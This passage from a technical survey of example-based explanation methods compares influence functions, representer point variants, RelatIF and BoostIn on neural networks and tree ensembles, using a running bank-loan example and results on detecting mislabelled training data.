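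But the formula still contains the factor ∂L/∂logitᵢ, which is as large as before for a badly fitted example. Koh and Liang pointed out that influence functions give more influence to training points with a high loss, so outliers can dominate. This is the main criticism in *RelatIF*. According to *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024), *RelatIF* found that high-loss examples turn up as explanations for many different inputs, and proposed a score that penalises an example for its effect on the whole model. The method it criticised already included an inverse Hessian.

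RPS-LJE did not eliminate repetition either. When Sui and colleagues used it to explain the same four cars, two of the cars still shared a top training image, and the other two each had a different one.

### Stability and examples judged by eye

Sui and colleagues varied the learning rate of the ascent step from 0.0005 to 0.01 to see whether the new method had replaced one sensitive setting with another. The top three training images for a test car stayed the same, in the same order. For this test image, even a learning rate of 10 made no difference, and a rate of 100 changed only the third training image. The ranking was probably stable because the gradient was so close to zero that θ* hardly moved. If so, the test supports using the method without tuning the learning rate, but it also shows that the ascent step adds little to an influence function.

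Sui and colleagues also trained a network with 4.81 million parameters to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. RPS-ℓ2 gave two different positive reviews the same three explanations. For a review that begins "This movie is good", RPS-LJE returned three positive reviews that also begin with "This". The influence function also returned two of these. Sui and colleagues suggest that an auditor could take this as a hint that the network associates the opening word with praise. They did not report changing the word to see whether the prediction changed.

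They criticise the influence function for sometimes explaining a positive review with a negative one. This objection is weak because an example with the opposite label can help a prediction, just as images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish. Similar wording and matching labels make a list of examples easier to read, but they do not show that the examples influenced the prediction.

The review comparison excluded, for every method, the training reviews that the network misclassified, because such reviews naturally have large gradients. This removed many of the points most likely to dominate a list, so the examples cannot show how well RPS-LJE handles them.

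Sui and colleagues judged all these lists by eye. They did not retrain the models without the listed images or reviews to check whether the predictions the lists were meant to explain would change, although they did retrain models in a separate experiment on finding wrong labels.

### Early stopping and damping

RPS-LJE assumes that the average gradient at the trained weights is close to zero, and its derivation sets that gradient to zero. Sui and colleagues say the assumption often holds in practice, but they name early stopping as an exception. Hammoudeh and Lowd credit the method with not presuming a stationary point, which is true only in the sense that it needs no refit.

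Suppose the engineers stop training the three-point model at θ = 0.05, before the weight reaches 0.111, where the loss is lowest. The expansion still gives the weight at that minimum, so the shares add up to 0.111 while the model outputs 0.05. The explanation then describes a model that nobody uses, which was the complaint against RPS-ℓ2.

If a network fits its training data perfectly, so that its last layer separates all the horses from all the cars, the logistic loss has no minimum without a penalty, because scaling up the weights always lowers it a little more. The curvature also shrinks towards zero as the predictions become more confident, which makes H⁻¹ unstable. Koh and Liang's remedy of adding a damping constant to the curvature would steady H⁻¹ here. They note that it corresponds to adding ℓ2 regularisation, and Sui and colleagues propose it for losses that are not convex.

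Damping can therefore have the same effect as the penalty. If the constant δ is much larger than the data's curvature, H⁻¹ is close to 1/δ in every direction, and the similarity becomes a plain dot product again. Apart from the common term, each share then has the RPS-ℓ2 form with 2λ = δ, and a few large weights can again dominate every list. A useful stability check would vary both δ and the learning rate, but Sui and colleagues report varying only the learning rate.

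### Later tests

There is little independent evidence on RPS-LJE for neural networks. In *Data-centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein Discrepancy*, Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu (2024) compared several explanation methods but left out RPS-LJE, reasoning that it and similar variants do not fundamentally improve on the performance of the classic methods. Wu had earlier co-authored the RPS-LJE paper.

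The experiment by Sarvmaili and colleagues is still relevant to the repair, because it included the influence function restricted to the last layer. They added slight noise to a training image, or flipped it, and checked whether each method ranked the original first among the explanations for the altered copy. On four image datasets with added noise, RPS-ℓ2, the influence function and a last-layer version of TracIn succeeded at most 10% of the time. Their own method, which compares how the model responds to small changes in each input, succeeded more than 80% of the time. They also found that the other three methods gave many test images of one class similar explanations.

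Sui and colleagues had got a better result from a similar test on text. They replaced one word in each of three training reviews, for example "love" with "like". Both RPS-LJE and the influence function ranked the original review first, while RPS-ℓ2 returned an unrelated one. Three examples are much weaker evidence than more than 300,000 runs on images. But both tests favor methods that rank similar training examples highly. If a network already fits a training image confidently, removing that image may barely change the prediction for a near-copy, and a method that estimates the effect of removal would be right to rank the image low.

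Yeh, Taly and colleagues tested removal using TracIn scores from different layers of their news classifier. For each layer, they deleted the training stories whose scores marked them as opponents of a prediction and then retrained, which should raise the classifier's score for the correct class. That score rose by an average of 0.045 when they used the first layer, but fell by 0.032 when they used the last. They did not run RPS-LJE, but it also uses only the last layer, and an inverse Hessian cannot recover information that the embeddings have lost. The best layer is still disputed. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) challenges the preference for the first layer, based on experiments with larger language models, including Llama-3.2 and Mistral 7B.

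## Why do these methods pick out mislabelled and unusual points?

Badly fitted examples rise to the top of so many lists because every score contains the training example's own error. For the bank's two-class loss, the last-layer gradient is eᵢφ(xᵢ), where the error eᵢ is the predicted default probability minus the recorded outcome. Apart from signs and factors that all examples share, this gives

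score of example i for input x = eᵢ · φ(xᵢ)ᵀMφ(x).

M is the identity matrix for RPS-ℓ2. It is H⁻¹ for the last-layer influence function and, apart from the common term, for RPS-LJE. Methods that cover the whole network replace φ with the gradient of the logit with respect to all the parameters, but they still multiply by eᵢ. Since eᵢ does not depend on x, a past loan with a large error is more likely to rank high in the explanation of any refusal.

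Setting x = xᵢ and explaining the loss gives the example's self-influence:

(1/n) eᵢ² φ(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(xᵢ).

Self-influence estimates how much the loss on a training example would rise if the model were trained without that example. The first factor is the squared error. The second is large when few other examples constrain the model in the direction of φ(xᵢ), so it measures how unusual the embedding is. In least-squares regression, the second factor divided by n is the data point's leverage. An example can therefore have high self-influence because its label is surprising, its input is unusual, or both.

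### Wrong, rare and ambiguous

A large error can have several causes. Here are four past loans from the bank's files:

| Past loan | Recorded outcome | Default probability | Error | Similar loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Repaid | 0.05 | 0.05 | Many, nearly all repaid |
| Wrong label | Defaulted (in fact repaid) | 0.05 | −0.95 | Many, nearly all repaid |
| Rare but correct | Repaid | 0.80 | 0.80 | Almost none |
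| Ambiguous | Defaulted | 0.50 | −0.50 | Many, about half repaid |

The bank should correct the second file, keep the third, and perhaps collect more information about borrowers like the fourth. It cannot tell from the errors alone which file needs which treatment. The four photographs that counted against "antelope" in the study by Yeh and colleagues were ambiguous in the same way.

The last column of the table does separate the cases, and *Neural Relation Graph* (Kim, Yun and Song, 2023) builds a method on this idea. The paper shows that an ImageNet photograph with a wrong label and one that fits no class well can both have a high loss, so a single score per image may not be enough to tell which problem it has. Their method compares each image with the others. Two images with similar embeddings get a positive relation if their labels agree and a negative one if they disagree. A wrongly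 labelled image has mostly negative relations, whereas an outlier's relations are all close to zero.

To test the method, Kim and colleagues changed 8% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs, to the class that a trained model ranked second. To catch 95% of the wrong labels, a reviewer would have had to check about 30% of the correct ones using their method, compared with 48% using the best of six simpler scores.

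### Examples the model has memorised

A large network can also fit a wrong or rare example individually, which makes the error on that example small. Suppose only one past loan paid for a fishing boat, and one entry of the embedding is 1 for such loans and 0 for all others. We use the squared loss from the three-point example, with a label of 1 and 2λn = 0.1. The trained weight on this entry is 1/1.1 = 0.909, which leaves an error of −0.091.

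If the bank deletes the loan and refits, the weight falls to zero, and the output for the next boat buyer falls from 0.909 to 0. The influence function predicts a fall of only 0.083, about a tenth of the true effect, because it uses the loan's small remaining error and assumes that the curvature stays the same, although nearly all of the curvature came from that loan. The representer value is 0.909, which equals the true fall here because no other loan affects this weight.

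According to Brophy and colleagues, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measure memorisation by training many models on random subsets of the data, then comparing the models trained on an example with those that were not. The models have memorised an example if they do well on it only when they have trained on it. When Brophy and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees, they trained 4,000 models, each on 70% of the data.

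Memorising a training point can be useful. If the boat loan is recorded correctly, memorising it may help the bank's model assess the next boat buyer, whereas memorising a clerical error can only make its predictions worse. This matters to anyone who cleans data automatically. Brophy and colleagues cite work by Braun and others on medical images, which gave less weight to training images with abnormal influence scores and produced more accurate and robust models. On data with many rare but genuine diseases, the same step could give too little weight to the only examples of them.

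Memorisation also makes wrong labels harder to find. In the ImageNet experiment, Kim and colleagues' method got worse at detecting them after the 30th of 50 passes through the data, and they suspect the network had begun to memorise the errors. Averaging the scores from four checkpoints saved during training improved every method they tried.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues added unrelated photographs with random labels to the training data. Low confidence was a poor way to find the added photographs, with an average precision of 0.335, where 1 is perfect. Scores based on distances between embeddings reached about 0.9. Kim and colleagues think the network had overfitted the added photographs and become confident about them.

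### Finding labels that researchers have flipped

Researchers usually test how well a score identifies wrong labels by flipping some labels in a clean dataset, training a model on the altered data, and ranking the training examples by that score. A simulated reviewer then checks the examples in that order and corrects any flipped labels. A good ranking lets the reviewer find most of the flips early.

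Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses. A logistic regression trained on these labels had a test accuracy of 0.55, barely above chance. Yeh and colleagues then ranked the photographs by the size of the representer weight αᵢ for the recorded label, and averaged the results over five random splits. A reviewer checking the photographs in this order found as many flipped labels as with the influence function, and the corrected data gave a higher test accuracy. Both rankings beat a random order.

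The size of αᵢ for the recorded label is (1 − q)/2λn, where q is the model's probability for that label. The loss is −log q. Both fall as q rises, so ranking examples by αᵢ gives the same order as ranking them by loss. In the experiment, therefore, the influence function found no more wrong labels than a list of the examples with the highest loss would have.

Sui and colleagues flipped 20–30% of the labels in three datasets and ranked the examples for a reviewer to check. They ranked them by self-influence or, for the representer methods, by the size of an example's contribution to its own prediction, and retrained after each 5% of the data was checked. After the reviewer had checked 40% of the car and horse photographs, RPS-LJE had found about 60 more wrong labels than RPS-ℓ2, a lead of 3 percentage points. On film reviews the lead was about 1 point, or 35 labels. On credit records, which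 they classified with boosted trees, RPS-LJE did slightly better than the influence function, but they did not run RPS-ℓ2. They did not include sorting by loss as a baseline.

Brophy and colleagues compared influence methods with sorting by loss. They corrupted 40% of the labels in 22 tabular datasets and trained four kinds of boosted trees. They scored each training example by its total influence on a sample of held-out cases, rather than by self-influence, and checked the most harmful examples first, up to 30% of the data. The best two methods were BoostIn, an adaptation of TracIn to trees, and a simplified influence function. Both had a slightly better average rank than sorting by loss, but all three found about the same number of wrong labels.

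On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues report that sorting by loss was slightly better than TracIn, with an average precision of 0.465 compared with 0.449 when scores were averaged over four checkpoints. The loss also takes less computation, because it needs no gradients. For their larger network, computing a gradient for every image took about three times as long as computing the embeddings.

### Why a good ranking need not be a good explanation

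Unlike most tests of explanations, the flipping test has a known right answer. It is also useful in practice, since many datasets contain wrong labels. But it mostly tests the factor eᵢ. Self-influence and αᵢ do not involve a new input, and Brophy and colleagues' totals average over many inputs. A method could therefore do very well on this test and still give every refused applicant the same list of past loans.

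A method can do well on the flipping test even if it explains individual predictions poorly. Sui and colleagues criticised RPS-ℓ2 for giving four cars the same explanation, yet in their own flipping test it came within 3 points of the method they designed to replace it. Sorting by loss is a more extreme case. A list of the bank's 20 worst-fitted loans is not a sensible explanation for one particular refusal, but it does about as well on the test as the best explanation methods.

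A poor result on the test is also hard to interpret. It may mean that the score doesn't depend on the recorded labels, as with RPS-ℓ2 when the last layer is refitted to the network's own outputs. This is a serious defect in a tool for cleaning data, but it matters less for finding the borrowers who most resemble the applicant.

Random flips are also unusually easy to find, because each mislabelled example is surrounded by similar examples with correct labels. Real errors are often systematic. If one branch of the bank recorded every late payment as a default, the model would learn that pattern and fit the branch's files with little error. Kim and colleagues tested their method on more realistic errors, using the ImageNet validation images whose labels human experts had revised. It still did better than the simpler scores, but only slightly. With the same type of network as before, its average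 precision was 0.733, against 0.708 for the best alternative.

Tailor and colleagues tested an extreme kind of systematic error by adding a small pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and giving those images the label of a different class. The network learned this association almost perfectly and assigned the wrong class to new images with the pattern. For each of these new images, 50 altered training images were responsible. The influence function placed only 5.8% of them among its top 50, whereas ranking by the similarity of embeddings found 98.5%. The influence function probably missed most of them because the network fitted the altered images so well that their errors had almost vanished. A method that is good at finding randomly flipped labels can therefore miss wrong labels that determine a prediction.

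### RelatIF: influence relative to overall effect

Barshan and colleagues propose a score, RelatIF, to get explanations that are specific to one prediction. The influence function estimates how the prediction would change if a training example gained a fixed amount of weight. RelatIF instead allows each example to change the model by the same amount, and ranks the examples by how much they would then change the prediction.

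The derivation takes three steps. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss on example i.

1. Raising the example's weight by ε moves the parameters by about −εH⁻¹gᵢ and changes the test loss by about ε times the influence.
2. If the parameters may move by at most a distance δ, the largest allowed ε is δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.
3. The largest possible change in the test loss is therefore δ times the influence divided by ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. Since δ is the same for every example, we can drop it.

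A second version limits the change in the model's losses rather than in its parameters. It divides the influence by the square root of the example's self-influence. The two versions gave similar lists in practice.

Both scores can be read as a cosine. The influence is the dot product of the movement of the parameters and the test gradient, so it depends on the lengths of both vectors and the angle between them. After dividing by the length of the movement, the score depends only on the angle and the length of the test gradient, which is the same for every training example.

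Suppose one past loan moves two parameters by (3, 4) and a more ordinary loan moves them by (0.5, 0.1). For an applicant whose test gradient is (1, 0), the loans' influences are 3 and 0.5, but their cosines with the gradient are 0.60 and 0.98. For an applicant whose gradient is (0, 1), the influences are 4 and 0.1. The first loan's influence is large in both cases because its vector is long, although the vector is not exactly aligned with either gradient.

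The division also removes the size of the training error from the score. Tailor and colleagues show this for models with a single output, where gᵢ is the error eᵢ times the gradient of the output. The size of the error cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but its sign remains because the square root of eᵢ² is |eᵢ|. The label therefore still determines whether an example supports or opposes the prediction, although Tailor and colleagues conclude that the score does not depend on the label. The misrecorded loan in the table gets a score of the same size as a correctly recorded loan with the same embedding, but with the opposite sign. Its large error no longer raises its score relative to the thousands of loans that the model fits well.

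Barshan and colleagues listed the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images, then counted the distinct examples across all the lists. If no two lists overlapped, there would be 50,000. They also recorded the average probability that the model gave to these examples' labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10: distinct examples | CIFAR-10: mean probability | MNIST: distinct examples | MNIST: mean probability |
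|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 4,869 | 0.511 | 4,984 | 0.268 |
| RelatIF, limit on parameters | 26,381 | 0.910 | 29,317 | 0.922 |
| RelatIF, limit on losses | 26,550 | 0.920 | 30,431 | 0.930 |

The paper's text gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures for RelatIF: 26,430 examples and a mean probability of 0.928. By either set of figures, RelatIF's lists drew on more than five times as many examples as the influence function's lists, and the model fitted those examples much better. This confirms that the division has the effect the algebra predicts, but it doesn't show that the new lists are more accurate.

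A network that guesses the language of a surname illustrates the difference. It correctly classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. The influence function's top examples were Russian names such as Tokovoi and Bakai, all of which the network mistook for Japanese. RelatIF returned names such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov, which share the ending "kov". The second list is much easier to understand. But the first may be correct about the effect of removing those names from the training set, because training on a Russian name that the network gets wrong pushes it strongly towards predicting "Russian", and part of that effect carries over to other names.

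### Should an explanation leave out the outlier?

Barshan and colleagues argue that high-loss examples are unsatisfying for an end user because they do not "inspire confidence in the model", which is a weak reason to leave them out. If one misrecorded loan affected hundreds of refusals, the applicants have good reason to lose confidence, and leaving the loan out makes the explanation less true. Barshan and colleagues accept that someone debugging a model may want to see both lists. They did not test either list on users.

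In their removal experiment, they took 100 handwritten test digits, deleted the training image that each method ranked as most helpful for each digit, and retrained a logistic regression. The loss on the test digit rose by an average of 0.0106 for the influence function's choices and about 0.0085 for RelatIF's, with standard errors of 0.002 to 0.003. Deleting the nearest neighbour raised it by 0.0048. For this simple model, RelatIF's images therefore had about four fifths of the effect on the loss that the influence function's had, while moving the parameters only a tenth as far.

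That result is encouraging, but it covers only one model with no hidden layers and only the top image in each list. RelatIF's scores also do not estimate the leave-one-out effect, because they leave out the error. A loan with an error of 0.001 can get the same score as one with an error of 0.9, even if deleting the first would change almost nothing. This makes the score closer to a measure of resemblance. RelatIF still does more than find similar-looking images, since on CIFAR-10 its lists shared only 2.6–5.6% of their examples with lists of nearest neighbours.

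*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) objects to RelatIF on different grounds. It agrees that mislabelled and ambiguous examples tend to turn up as explanations for any input, but points out that they can be informative when the input is itself ambiguous. If the applicant is a borderline case, a similar borderline borrower whom the bank recorded as a defaulter may reveal the rule staff used to assign labels. A method that penalises every badly fitted example would rank that borrower lower.

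Their own method keeps outliers if they are close to the input. It sorts the influential examples into four groups, according to whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they have the predicted label. For a prediction that looks correct, it shows supporting examples, whether or not they have the predicted label. For an ambiguous prediction it shows both supporting and opposing examples, and for a wrong one it shows all four groups. This sensibly avoids choosing one list for everyone, but somebody must first decide whether the prediction looks right.

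A simpler option would be to show each past loan's influence on this applicant alongside its self-influence, as a measure of its overall effect. A loan with high values for both is probably an outlier that affects many decisions, and the bank should check its label. A loan with high influence but low self-influence is more specific to the applicant. The bank would still miss the boat loan, because its small error makes both values low.

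### Credit for reducing uncertainty

Tailor and colleagues avoid the training error from the start, because their score measures how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without an example. To get a measure of uncertainty from an ordinary trained network, they approximate it by a Gaussian process, a model that attaches a variance to each prediction. For one training example, the score is

½ log(1 + c² / (v(σ² − vᵢ))).

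Here v is the variance of the prediction being explained, vᵢ is the variance of the prediction for training example i, and c is the covariance between the two predictions. The constant σ² represents noise in the labels. The formula does not include the recorded label of example i, but labels still matter indirectly because the variances come from a network trained on them.

Tailor and colleagues' formula treats wrong labels and rare inputs differently. A misrecorded loan of a common type gets a low score, because many similar loans keep the variance low without it. The boat loan gets a high score for the next boat buyer, because the bank has no other evidence about such loans. RelatIF would also rank the boat loan highly for this buyer, but in general the two scores treat unusual inputs in opposite ways. RelatIF divides c by the square root of vᵢ, so a high variance lowers the score. In the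 other formula, a higher vᵢ makes the denominator smaller and raises the score.

In the experiment with the altered CIFAR-10 images, the score ranked all the responsible training images in its top 50. Tailor and colleagues also took images that a network classified correctly, deleted the highest-scoring training examples of the same class, retrained the network, and counted how many of the predictions became wrong. On CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing photographs, deletions guided by their score changed more predictions than deletions guided by the influence function. TRAK, a method that combines gradients with random projections, came very close to their score on CIFAR-10. On a text dataset, the influence function did best when only a few examples were deleted.

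These results show that a score can leave out the training error and still find examples that matter to a prediction. Tailor and colleagues acknowledge that the restriction to one class may have helped. It prevented any method from choosing examples with a different label, which probably include many of the strongest opponents of a prediction.

They also used the methods to choose a small training set. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, a variant of their score gave a test accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 30.8% for random images and 23.2% for images chosen by the influence function. Much of the influence function's shortfall came from uneven numbers of images per class rather than from outliers, and choosing equal numbers improved its result substantially.

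The score is never negative, so an auditor cannot use it to tell the refused applicant whether a past loan counted for or against her. It would also score the misrecorded loan no higher than a correctly labelled copy, even if correcting that one label would have changed the bank's decision.

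## How can such explanations be carried over to tree ensembles?

The methods so far differentiate a loss with respect to a network's weights, but the tests in a decision tree have no useful derivative. Suppose one of the bank's trees splits borrowers at "debts above 50% of income". Moving the threshold to 50.1% changes nothing unless some borrower's debts lie between the two values, in which case that borrower jumps to another leaf. Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* that a small change to the training set also either leaves a tree's splits exactly as they were or alters them suddenly, whereas the values in its leaves change more smoothly.

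Most methods for trees therefore adopt the fixed-structure assumption, under which removing a loan may change the leaf values but not the splits. Brophy and colleagues note that without this assumption, the methods would have to consider every way the splits could change. The assumption makes the calculation feasible but leaves out any influence a loan has on the splits. If a single unusual loan caused a tree to split on fishing boats, these methods would not capture that effect.

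### Random forests

A random forest's output is already a weighted average of training labels, so no derivative is needed to find the weights. Suppose a forest has two trees, each trained on the same four past loans. The applicant shares a leaf with loans 1 and 2 in one tree and with loans 2, 3 and 4 in the other. Each tree contributes half of the output, divided equally among the loans in the applicant's leaf. Loan 1 gets a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, loan 2 gets 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, and loans 3 and 4 get 1/6 each. If borrowers defaulted on every loan except loan 3, the labels are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the predicted default probability is 1/4 + 5/12 + 1/6 = 0.83.

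| Past loan | Label | Weight | Share (weight × label) | Change in output if removed, same splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | +0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

With the splits fixed, a loan's weight is exactly how much the output would rise if its label changed from 0 to 1. The effect of removing the loan can be very different. Loan 1 supplies almost a third of the output, but removing it changes nothing because loan 2 keeps the average of their leaf at 1. Removing loan 3 has the largest effect, although its share of the output is zero.

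Removing a loan with label y from a leaf of n loans with average label v changes the leaf's value by (v − y)/(n − 1), so removal has an effect only if the loan's label differs from the average. The weights don't include this difference. A badly fitted loan therefore doesn't automatically top every applicant's list, as it can under RPS-ℓ2, but the weights also predict the effect of removal poorly.

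The calculation is more complicated for real forests, because a bootstrap sample can contain the same loan several times or not at all. In *Example-Based Explanations of Random Forest Predictions*, Boström (2023) counts each training example as many times as it was drawn for a tree, and gives it no weight in trees for which it wasn't drawn. The resulting sums exactly matched the predictions of scikit-learn's forests, for both regression and class probabilities.

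Statisticians had long used a cruder measure called proximity. Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, defined it as the fraction of trees in which two points share a leaf. Weighting the training labels by these proximities does not reproduce the forest's predictions. According to *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022), this is because fully grown trees always separate the points they trained on by class, so the proximities exaggerate how distinct the classes are. The paper's replacement measure scores a training point using only the trees that did not train on it. In each of those trees, the training points that share its leaf get a weight of one divided by the number of training draws in the leaf.

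Rhodes and colleagues prove that these weights reproduce the forest's out-of-bag predictions, which are its predictions for each training point using only the trees that were not trained on that point. On sonar recordings, the forest's out-of-bag error rate was 16.9%. The error rate of predictions from Breiman's proximities differed from that by 14.5 percentage points, while the new weights matched it. Across 19 datasets, the error rate from the new weights was always within 0.8 points of the out-of-bag rate, and the researchers attribute the gaps to ties that the forest broke at random. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) includes the repeated draws explicitly in the formula and also applies it to new inputs.

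The proof for forests that vote assumes that every leaf contains a single class. If the bank stops growing its trees before its leaves reach that point, a leaf with three defaults and two repayments still counts as one whole vote for "default", but the weights of the three defaults add up to only three fifths of a vote. Forests that average probabilities do not have this problem.

*Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024) describes the weights as the only ones that exactly recover the forest's predictions. This is true if the leaves stay fixed and the same weights must work for every possible set of labels. With the bank's actual labels, other weights can give the same prediction. For example, moving 0.1 of weight from loan 1 to loan 2 leaves the output at 0.83, since both borrowers defaulted.

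Even when the weights are exact, an explanation can include many training examples. Boström predicted a property of chemical compounds with forests of 100 trees, trained on about 3,800 compounds at a time. On average, 54 training compounds had some weight in a prediction when the forest estimated the property's value, and 566 did when it predicted only whether the value was above or below the mean. The second number is higher because leaves reach a single class after fewer splits and so contain more compounds. With 1,000 trees, the averages rose to 256 and 1,808, but the predictions barely improved.

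Boström shortened the lists considerably by predicting from only the examples with the largest weights and rescaling those weights to add up to 1. This kept or improved accuracy. The explanation is then exact for the shortened predictor, not for the original forest, so it would help the refused applicant only if the bank had used the shortened predictor to decide her case.

### Boosted trees with a squared loss

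In a boosted ensemble, each tree fits the errors left by the trees before it, so a training point's label can affect a prediction through leaves that the point itself never enters. *AXIL* (Geertsema and Lu, 2023) shows that the output is still an exact weighted sum of the training labels if the loss is the squared error and the splits are fixed. The starting value is the mean label, which is a weighted sum. Each tree then adds the average residual in a leaf, multiplied by the learning rate η. A residual is a label minus the current output, which is itself a weighted sum of labels, so the output remains a weighted sum after each tree.

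Let K be a table whose row i holds the label weights for prediction i, and let Wₜ be the operation that averages over the leaves of tree t. With I as the identity matrix, each tree updates the table by

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ + ηWₜ(I − Kₜ₋₁).

We can trace the weights using the same four loans, but now the second tree corrects the first. The applicant again shares a leaf with loans 1 and 2 in the first tree and with loans 2, 3 and 4 in the second. Loans 3 and 4 are in the first tree's other leaf, loan 1 is alone in the second tree's other leaf, and η is 0.5.

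1. Before any tree, every label has a weight of 0.25.
2. The first tree raises the weights of loans 1 and 2 to 0.375 and lowers those of loans 3 and 4 to 0.125.
3. The second tree changes the four weights to 0.271, 0.438, 0.146 and 0.146.

With labels 1, 1, 0 and 1, the output is 0.854. In the last step, loan 1 loses weight although it is not in the applicant's leaf. Its label had already raised the output for loan 2, so the second tree had a smaller residual to add. This indirect effect can make a weight negative. With η = 1, loan 1 would have a weight of −1/6 for an applicant who landed with loans 3 and 4 in the first tree and with loans 2, 3 and 4 in the second.

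Each prediction's weights add up to 1. If every tree trains on all the data, each label's weights also add up to 1 across the predictions for the training set. A loan with unusually high weight for some borrowers must therefore have low or negative weight for others, so it cannot dominate every explanation.

The full table would be enormous for a large dataset, but Geertsema and Lu compute single rows by working backwards through the trees. Explaining ten predictions took about 12 seconds with 100 trees and a million training points. The calculation needs only the learning rate and a record of which training points reached which leaves. If each tree was trained on a random subset, it also needs a record of the points in each subset, which LightGBM, a boosting library, does not provide.

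The decomposition does not cover the bank's classifier. Boosting with the logistic loss starts from the log-odds of default in the training data, and the effect of one label on the log-odds depends on the other labels. Going from 1 default in 100 loans to 2 raises the log-odds by 0.70, but going from 50 to 51 raises them by only 0.04. Later trees add more nonlinearity because every residual is computed with the sigmoid. Geertsema and Lu prove that the output of a one-tree classifier is never a weighted sum of the labels, except on trivial datasets. They also prove that the output of a classifier with more trees could be such a sum only if later terms happened to cancel the nonlinearity exactly.

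### Refitting the leaves of a boosted classifier

For classifiers, most methods instead ask how the leaf values would respond if a loan were missing. A boosting program typically sets the value of a leaf to

θ = −η Σgⱼ / (Σhⱼ + λ),

where the sums run over the loans in the leaf, and gⱼ and hⱼ are the first and second derivatives of loan j's loss with respect to its current output. For the bank's loss, g is p − y and h is p(1 − p), where p is the default probability before the new tree. Take a leaf with two defaults and one repayment, all with p = 0.5, and let η = 0.1 and λ = 0. The leaf's value is 0.1 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.067. Without the repaid loan, it would be 0.1 × 1/0.5 = 0.2.

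LeafRefit, one of the methods that Sharchilev and colleagues propose, carries such changes through the whole ensemble. To remove a loan, it goes through the trees in their original order and does the following for each:

1. It takes the loan out of its leaf.
2. It recomputes every leaf value from the remaining loans, using their updated outputs.
3. It adds the new leaf values to the outputs, which changes the derivatives for the next tree.

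Because of the last step, a change in one tree alters the later trees. In the four-loan ensemble, removing loan 1 lowers the applicant's output after the first tree from 0.875 to 0.833. The output for loan 2 falls by the same amount, which leaves a larger residual for the second tree to correct. In that tree, the value of the leaf with loans 2, 3 and 4 rises from −0.021 to 0, which offsets half of the fall in the applicant's output, even though loan 1 was never in that leaf. The applicant's final output changes by −0.021. Removing loan 3 changes it much more, by +0.146.

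LeafRefit explains the bank's own ensemble, and it gives the exact leave-one-out effect of a loan if removing that loan would leave every split unchanged. Because removing one loan can alter the outputs for all the others, scoring every loan takes on the order of Tn² steps, or ten billion for 100 trees and 10,000 loans.

LeafInfluence replaces removal with a derivative, as Koh and Liang did for networks. It gives loan i a weight wᵢ in the training loss and measures how each leaf value responds to a very small change in that weight. Apart from the learning rate and λ, the response is

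∂θ/∂wᵢ = −[ 1ᵢ(gᵢ + hᵢθ) + Σⱼ(hⱼ + kⱼθ)Jᵢⱼ ] / Σhⱼ.

Here 1ᵢ is 1 if loan i is in the leaf and 0 otherwise, kⱼ is the third derivative of loan j's loss, and Jᵢⱼ is the change in loan j's output that has built up over the earlier trees. The part with gᵢ is the direct effect, and the sum over j is the cascade. The direct effect is roughly the error that remains after the leaf's correction, so it is zero for a loan that the leaf corrects perfectly, just as it is zero in a forest for a loan whose outcome equals its leaf's average.

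Sharchilev and colleagues argue that the fixed-structure assumption is safe for this derivative, because a small enough change in weight doesn't change the splits. But deleting a loan reduces its weight to zero, which may change them. LeafInfluence therefore accurately describes how the bank's ensemble responds to slight reweighting, but its estimates of the effect of deletion are less certain.

Sharchilev and colleagues also propose shortcuts. One, SinglePoint, ignores changes in the outputs for all other loans. Another follows the cascade only through the few leaves where the accumulated change is largest, because they reason that large changes tend to keep growing. Such shortcuts matter in practice because Brophy and colleagues found the full LeafInfluence slower than retraining the ensemble from scratch.

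### Adding up effects tree by tree

Brophy and colleagues designed BoostIn to avoid the cascade. Like TracIn, it adds up a training example's contributions over the course of training, with each new tree as one step. A past loan contributes only in trees where it shares a leaf with the applicant. There, its contribution is

η · g_test · (gᵢ + hᵢθ) / (Σhⱼ + λ),

where g_test is the gradient of the applicant's loss at that stage. A positive total marks a proponent. A loan that never shares a leaf with the applicant gets zero, however much it changed the outputs of loans that do.

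The stage matters because the gradient shrinks as the prediction becomes more confident. If the applicant's predicted probability of default rose from 0.5 early in training to 0.85 at the end, the size of her gradient for "will default" fell from 0.5 to 0.15. BoostIn therefore gives the same change to a leaf more than three times as much weight in an early tree as in a late one. The SinglePoint version of LeafInfluence uses the final gradient for every tree.

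BoostIn scores the real ensemble, but its scores describe how a loan contributed to the prediction during training, which can differ from how the prediction would change if the model were trained without that loan. An auditor can still compute the scores after training, because a boosted ensemble retains every earlier version of the model. Its first 50 trees, for example, are the model after 50 rounds.

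### TREX and TreeSim

TREX adapts the representer method of Yeh and colleagues. Brophy and Lowd (2020) introduced it for random forests and boosted trees. Since trees have no gradients to work with, they build a similarity measure from the trees and fit a second model to it, either a kernel logistic regression or a support vector machine. In the later version for boosted trees, Brophy and colleagues proceed as follows:

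1. Turn each input into a vector with one entry for every leaf in the ensemble. The entry is 1/n for a leaf that the input reaches, where n is the number of training points in that leaf, and 0 for all other leaves.
2. Measure the similarity of two inputs by the dot product of their vectors. This is the tree kernel.
3. Fit a linear model with an ℓ2 penalty to these vectors so that it approximates the ensemble.
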